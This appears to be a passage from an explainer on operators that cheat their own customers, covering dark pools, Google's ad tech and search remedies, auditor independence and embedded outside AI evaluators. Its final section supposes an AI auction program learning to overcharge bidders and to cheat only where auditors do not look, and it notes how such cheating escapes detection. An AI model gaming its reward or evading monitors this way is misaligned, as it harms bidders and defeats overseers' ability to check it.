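| Evaluator inside the company | Whatever the company agrees to show | Varies | Months | Depends on what the evaluator may publish |
| Break-up | None needed afterwards | The operator, and customers during the change | Years, longer with appeals | Removes the gain from favouring an affiliate |

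### A trading venue that traded against its customers

Financial regulators dealt with cheating operators before the ad tech cases reached court. A dark pool is a private share-trading venue that doesn't display orders. A pension fund that wants a million shares may use one because other traders would raise their prices if they saw the order. The operator can still see the order, so customers have to trust it not to misuse that information.

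In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalized ITG, a broker that ran a dark pool called POSIT. ITG had told customers that it traded only on their behalf. But from April 2010 to July 2011 it ran a secret trading desk, Project Omega, which used a live feed of customers' orders and traded against some of them in POSIT. Customers had no way to notice, because a dark pool hides who is on the other side of a trade. ITG admitted wrongdoing and paid $20.3 million, including the desk's entire revenue of about $2.1 million.

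Pipeline, another dark pool operator, had paid $1 million in 2011. It had advertised its pool as a place where genuine buyers and sellers met, but its own affiliate was on the other side of most trades. In 2016 Barclays and Credit Suisse paid a combined $154 million to the SEC and New York's attorney general in cases over how they had described and run their pools.

Dark pools used to file descriptions of their operations confidentially. The SEC then adopted Form ATS-N in 2018, which requires pools that trade listed shares to publish whether the operator or its affiliates trade there, who can see customers' orders and how the pool matches them. Pools also have to file material changes at least 30 days before making them.

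ITG could have lied on the form, but the form makes a lie easier to punish. An investigator who finds a secret trading desk can point to a specific false answer without having to argue about what "trading only for customers" meant.

### When cheating pays

Suppose an operator gains G by cheating, gets caught with probability p, and loses F if caught, counting everything it has to repay. Cheating pays on average if

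G > p × F.

ITG's desk brought in about $2.1 million, and the settlement cost ITG $20.3 million. At those figures, cheating would have been worthwhile for any operator that put its chance of getting caught below about 10%. The true F was higher, because ITG also lost business and its share price fell when the investigation became public. A monopolist would lose fewer customers, so its F consists mostly of the legal penalty.

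If an operator only has to give back its gain (F = G), cheating pays unless detection is certain. American antitrust law lets injured firms recover three times their losses. If those losses equal the operator's gain, triple damages deter cheating only when the probability of detection, p, is above one third. Delay weakens deterrence further. Google's Bernanke program stayed hidden for eight years, and at a discount rate of 10% a year, a fine due in eight years costs the operator less than half as much as the same fine due today.

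The operator can also choose how much to cheat. Suppose that taking the whole gap between the two highest bids would earn it $10 million, and taking a fraction x of the gap would earn 10x. Larger overcharges are easier to spot, so let the chance of detection be x². With a fine of $20 million, the average profit in millions is

10x − 20x².

Taking the whole gap would lose the operator $10 million on average, but taking a quarter of it earns $1.25 million. If the fine doubles to $40 million, the most profitable fraction falls to an eighth and the profit to $0.625 million. In this example, no fine, however large, makes honesty the most profitable choice, because very small overcharges are so hard to detect. But if a better detection method raised the chance of detection from x² to x, a $20 million fine would make every overcharge unprofitable.

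### What the US government asked for in the ad tech case

When Google Ads buys through AdX, Google collects the usual 20% exchange fee, which would otherwise go to a rival exchange. Google therefore gains by steering bids to AdX as long as it owns it. In the remedies phase of the Virginia case, the government asked Judge Brinkema to remove this incentive by ordering Google to sell AdX.

The US Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX within twelve months. It also wanted Google to release its ad server's final auction logic, the code that makes the last decision about which ad fills a slot, as open source under a neutral administrator. If competition hadn't returned after three years, Google would have had to sell the rest of the ad server too. Half of Google's revenue from AdX and the ad server would have gone into a fund, partly to help publishers switch (Montoya, 2026, *A Deep Dive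 into the Antitrust Remedies*).

A sale would have ended Google's conflict of interest, though a new owner would still want high prices and might have affiliates of its own. Open code would have let publishers read the rule for the final decision, but it wouldn't have proved that Google was running that version or that the bids reaching it were complete. The possibility of a later sale would have acted as a large penalty, F, during those three years.

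In a brief before the remedies trial, the Department of Justice called Google's common control of the ad server, exchange and buying tool the "root of the evil". Its lawyers also warned that Google would manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). In the terms used above, they thought p would stay low whatever the court ordered, so only a lower G would help. Montoya writes that the plaintiffs also presented evidence that Google had repeatedly replaced one self-serving policy with another when customers objected, and had violated remedies that authorities abroad had ordered.

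Google replied that a break-up would damage a system that handles 55 million requests per second and that publishers depend on. It argued that separating the tools would lower publishers' revenue and raise advertisers' costs. According to Google's post-trial brief, the plaintiffs' lead economist conceded under questioning by the judge that divestiture wouldn't be needed if behavioural remedies were well crafted and enforced. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether anyone could enforce those remedies.

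### Why the judge refused a sale

On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected all three structural proposals. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that divestiture was "neither realistic nor needed". PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) lists several practical reasons: the lack of an obvious buyer, years of delay from appeals, a market that could change before a sale was complete, and the risk to small publishers that use the ad server for free. Microsoft might have been able to buy AdX, but the purchase would have led to its own antitrust review. Conduct rules could start to take effect within a year.

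Brinkema's legal reasons matter more for other operators. According to Montoya, she agreed with Google that courts don't order divestiture for unlawful tying. She also held that the purpose of a structural remedy isn't to provide "certainty" that a monopolist will have no incentive to break the law again. She thought data sharing and connections to rival products would achieve the same result as a sale with less disruption. Her concern that AI might threaten the growth of advertising on the open web made her more reluctant to restructure the market.

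Montoya objects that it was unfair to count the lack of a committed buyer against the plaintiffs, because no serious buyer commits before examining the business. The objection about certainty is also questionable, because a court doesn't need certainty to prefer a remedy that lowers G over one that depends on catching breaches. But the practical problems were real. If appeals had delayed a sale until 2029, publishers would have been left with the old system until then.

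The ruling also affects other firms, because a platform that thinks a break-up is very unlikely will give the threat little weight. US agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials of Amazon and Apple still to come.

### What Google has to do instead

The ruling requires Google to connect both AdX and its ad server to Prebid, the open-source software that many publishers use for header bidding. Google must also send live AdX bids to rival ad servers. A publisher can then leave Google's ad server, take its past data with it, and still sell to the advertisers who buy through AdX. The ruling also bans First Look and Last Look and ends the unified pricing rules, so publishers can again set different price floors for different bidders.

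The non-discrimination duties are harder to check. Google's ad server has to treat other exchanges as it treats AdX, Google's own exchange, and Google Ads may not steer bids to AdX unless advertisers' return targets require it. Google could cite that exception to justify favoring AdX. Suppose its software predicts that a slot will bring Ana 10.20 in sales if she buys it through AdX and 10 if she buys it elsewhere. Sending her bid to AdX would appear to serve her interests, but Google wrote the software that made the prediction. A monitor would have to compare many such predictions with the sales that followed.

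An ad server's operator can also put an exchange at a disadvantage by delaying its bid requests. If the ad server waits 100 milliseconds for bids and Ben's exchange needs 90, sending the request 20 milliseconds late will make the exchange miss the deadline. The publisher sees only a late bid. Rijo reported when the order came out that the government had listed delays and altered data signals among the ways Google might regain its advantage. Google itself proposed equal speed and equal data for all routes.

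The News International's *Google adtech faces 6 years of restrictions after antitrust trial* (2026) reports that a monitor, a technical committee and a compliance officer at Google will have access to source code and algorithms and can interview employees. With the code and the timing logs, they could find a deliberate delay that no publisher could prove. They may have more trouble with a connection that works but is awkward to use, a risk that PubMatic's chief executive, Rajeev Goel, compared to needing a new charger for every device.

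Google's duties cover display ads on open websites but not apps, social media, search or streaming television. They also exempt Display & Video 360, the tool for large advertisers through which Google ran Project Poirot. Index Exchange alleges in a complaint, summarized by PPC Land, that Poirot cut bids on rival exchanges by as much as 90% while sending full bids to AdX. Brinkema rejected nearly all the provisions against retaliation, so a publisher that reports a breach has little special protection.

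The duties last six years and apply worldwide. Montoya expects about five years of real enforcement once it has been set up. She says the plaintiffs wanted fifteen years, though PPC Land's summary of their final proposal gives ten. The court can extend the term if Google hasn't met the requirements, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* (2026). A few more years of the same duties is a mild penalty compared with the forced sale that the government wanted to keep as a fallback.

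On 2 October the two sides filed a 41-page draft of the final judgment, with their competing wordings in square brackets. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's version could make publishers outside the United States wait up to 24 months. The parties also disagree about access to data and the monitor's authority, and Google wants to omit the plaintiffs' section on enforcement, which it considers unnecessary. Most duties would begin 60 days after Brinkema enters the judgment. She had not signed the draft when Rijo wrote on 6 October, and neither a judgment nor an appeal appears to have followed by early December. Google has said it will appeal the finding that it broke the law, and Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* (2025) estimated that a full appeal could take 18 to 30 months.

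Google's rivals are suing it for damages. Teads, an advertising company, claims that other exchanges would have sold 6.88 trillion more ad impressions between 2017 and 2023 if Google Ads had bid through them as competing tools do. Such suits could cost Google more than the conduct rules. A small publisher that lost a few thousand dollars is unlikely to sue alone.

### The European Commission's view that only a sale would work

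The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September 2025 for favouring its own ad services between 2014 and 2025. The decision covers much of the same conduct as the Virginia case. The Commission also took the preliminary view that only the sale of part of Google's services would end the conflict of interest (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

In November 2025 Google offered behavioural commitments close to what Brinkema later ordered, and in January 2026 it asked an EU court to annul the Commission's decision. The competition lawyer Damien Geradin called Google's package "entirely useless". Supporters of such a package can answer that similar duties will soon apply in the United States, so the Commission can see how well they work there before it orders something irreversible.

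The fine alone may not have been enough to deter the conduct. Spread over eleven years, it comes to about €270 million a year. If Google had expected a 50% chance of paying it, favouring its own services would have been profitable if it brought in more than about €134 million a year. Nobody outside Google knows how much it gained, but its ad sales are close to $400 billion a year.

The Commission had not chosen its remedy by mid-October 2026. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Check My Ads, which campaigns against abuses in online advertising, thinks the American ruling makes a forced sale in Europe unlikely but not impossible.

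### Telling advertisers when the auction changes

In the separate case about Google's search engine, Judge Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to publish material changes to its ad auctions. He wanted to stop Google from raising prices by quietly fine-tuning the auctions. A duty to follow the published rule would not have prevented this, because that rule left out the weights.

In the earlier example of Ana's search ad, lowering s, the power that sets how much click rates count, from 1 to 0.93 would raise her price from 4 to about 4.20. With a dated notice of the change, she could compare prices just before and after it and wouldn't have to guess whether competition had grown stronger.

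An advertiser can check more if the notice describes the change. A lower s raises the price of an ad that users click more often than the next ad down, lowers it if they click the ad less often, and has no effect if the two click rates are equal. An advertiser with hundreds of campaigns can estimate which case applies to each of its ads and check whether prices moved as expected. If prices rose for all of its ads, something else changed. It still can't recalculate any of its bills, because it doesn't know its rivals' bids and click rates, and Mehta refused to make Google give advertisers more detailed data on individual searches.

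The threshold for a material change should count the total change over a year or more. Google raised prices in small steps, and ten steps of 5% would compound to 63%. A threshold applied to each step separately could miss all of them.

Advertisers may learn more from the ad tech case. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google agreed during the remedies phase to disclose how its "black-box" auctions work. The disclosure would be more useful if it included the date of each change, because advertisers can test changes against their own bills.

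The search remedies are not final either. Google and the government have both appealed. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on 21 October, says the court had not yet scheduled oral argument.

### Who chooses the auditor

A monitor with full access is of little use if it prefers not to find breaches. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from an operator and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. Reporting a breach could cost the firm $5 million in fees, while staying silent costs it nothing unless someone else discovers the breach.

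Esther Duflo and other economists tested a remedy for this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Auctions are harder to measure than pollution, but a second auditor could rerun a sample of the stored auctions that the first one checked and compare results.

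The search case uses part of this approach. A five-member technical committee observes Google's compliance, and Mehta let the Justice Department decide the members' pay and terms of service, according to Law360's *DOJ Allowed To Dictate Pay, Term Of Google Search Watchers*. Google therefore can't reward a lenient member with a longer contract. The committee is independent of Google but not of the plaintiffs. Courthouse News reports that Mehta calls it an "instrument" to help the department enforce the remedies, though he will still hear serious objections from Google.

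During the ad tech trial, Brinkema said she would be very concerned about a monitor with "any stake in the outcome", according to Feiner, in *Google monopoly trial ad tech antitrust us search*. But few people understand ad auctions well without having worked for Google or one of its competitors. *Designing the Technical Committee*, a proposal for the search committee by Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), had contributions from university researchers and from employees of the rival search engine DuckDuckGo and the advertising firm adMarketplace. The employees' knowledge is useful, but their companies would gain from strict enforcement. A committee can use such people as witnesses and leave the findings to members who have no ties to either side and agree not to work for either for some years afterwards.

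### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them without a court order. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 that it had given access similar to that of employees to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

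OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators study AI models rather than auctions, but a marketplace could invite an outside evaluator in on similar terms. The limits on publication would then matter a great deal. The weights in a ranking formula are a trade secret, but they may also be the evidence that the operator favours its own products. If the operator can redact them, readers may learn only that the evaluator found a problem. One solution is to let the evaluator send the full report to a regulator and state in the public version whether any redaction affects the conclusion. Delaying publication makes sense while a company repairs a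 security flaw that criminals could exploit, but if an auction overcharges bidders, they lose more money every week that publication is delayed.

An invited evaluator can start much sooner than a monitor who has to wait for a lawsuit to end. But the operator and evaluator have to agree on the scope, and an operator with something to hide can keep it out of the evaluation or invite nobody.

### What changes when a program does the cheating

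Using an AI operator can considerably raise the chance of detection, because a monitor can copy the program and rerun old auctions. One program may also run many markets. Suppose 1,000 auction houses use the same biased program and each local audit has a 1% chance of exposing the bias. At least one audit will almost certainly expose it, which raises the chance of detection for every house if whoever finds the bias tells the others.

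Having an AI run the system also removes some of the ways cheating has come to light, such as Melissa Purser's objection to her husband's invoices and the internal documents and testimony in the Google cases. When a program has learned to overcharge on its own, there is no colleague who feels guilty enough to report it and no incriminating email. The program can also search for the most profitable small overcharge, like the quarter of the gap in the earlier example.

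Fines affect a program only through the firm that runs it. A program trained on this week's revenue will not respond to a fine that arrives in five years unless the firm changes the training. The firm could subtract expected fines from the revenue that the program is trained to maximize, but this rewards avoiding detection as much as following the rules, and the program may learn to cheat only where the auditors don't look. Having ordinary code choose the winner and set the price, as suggested earlier for AI-run markets, avoids this problem.

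Intent also becomes harder to prove. A fraud claim usually requires evidence that somebody knew a statement was false. Suppose a firm tells bidders that it runs an honest second-price auction, trains its program on revenue, and the program learns to raise the reserve after reading the bids. The firm's staff may not have known that the program did this. Investigators would then have to look at what the firm chose to train for, which tests it ran, and what it did after the first complaints. A law that requires proof of knowledge would benefit a firm that avoids testing so that it can truthfully say it didn't know.

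The law could instead hold the firm liable if it failed to test with reasonable care, or for any breach regardless of care. Liability regardless of care gives the firm the strongest reason to look for problems. In Erlei's experiments, a rule that made experts responsible for the result brought customers back to AI sellers they had otherwise avoided. Such liability is hardest on small firms that buy a program and can't inspect it. They could demand a guarantee from the developer, which can better test what the model learned. Bidders should still be able to claim from the firm they dealt with, because they may not know who built the model.

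After its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The passenger had the chatbot's promise in writing and could compare it with the airline's policy. An overcharged bidder has only a plausible bill, so even liability rules that favor bidders won't help unless a monitor or an auditor finds the breach first.

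The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and don't require proof of fault. They are due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, and cover injury, damage to property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. So if an AI auctioneer charged Ana 9 instead of 5, she would have to rely on her contract with the operator or on consumer and competition law.
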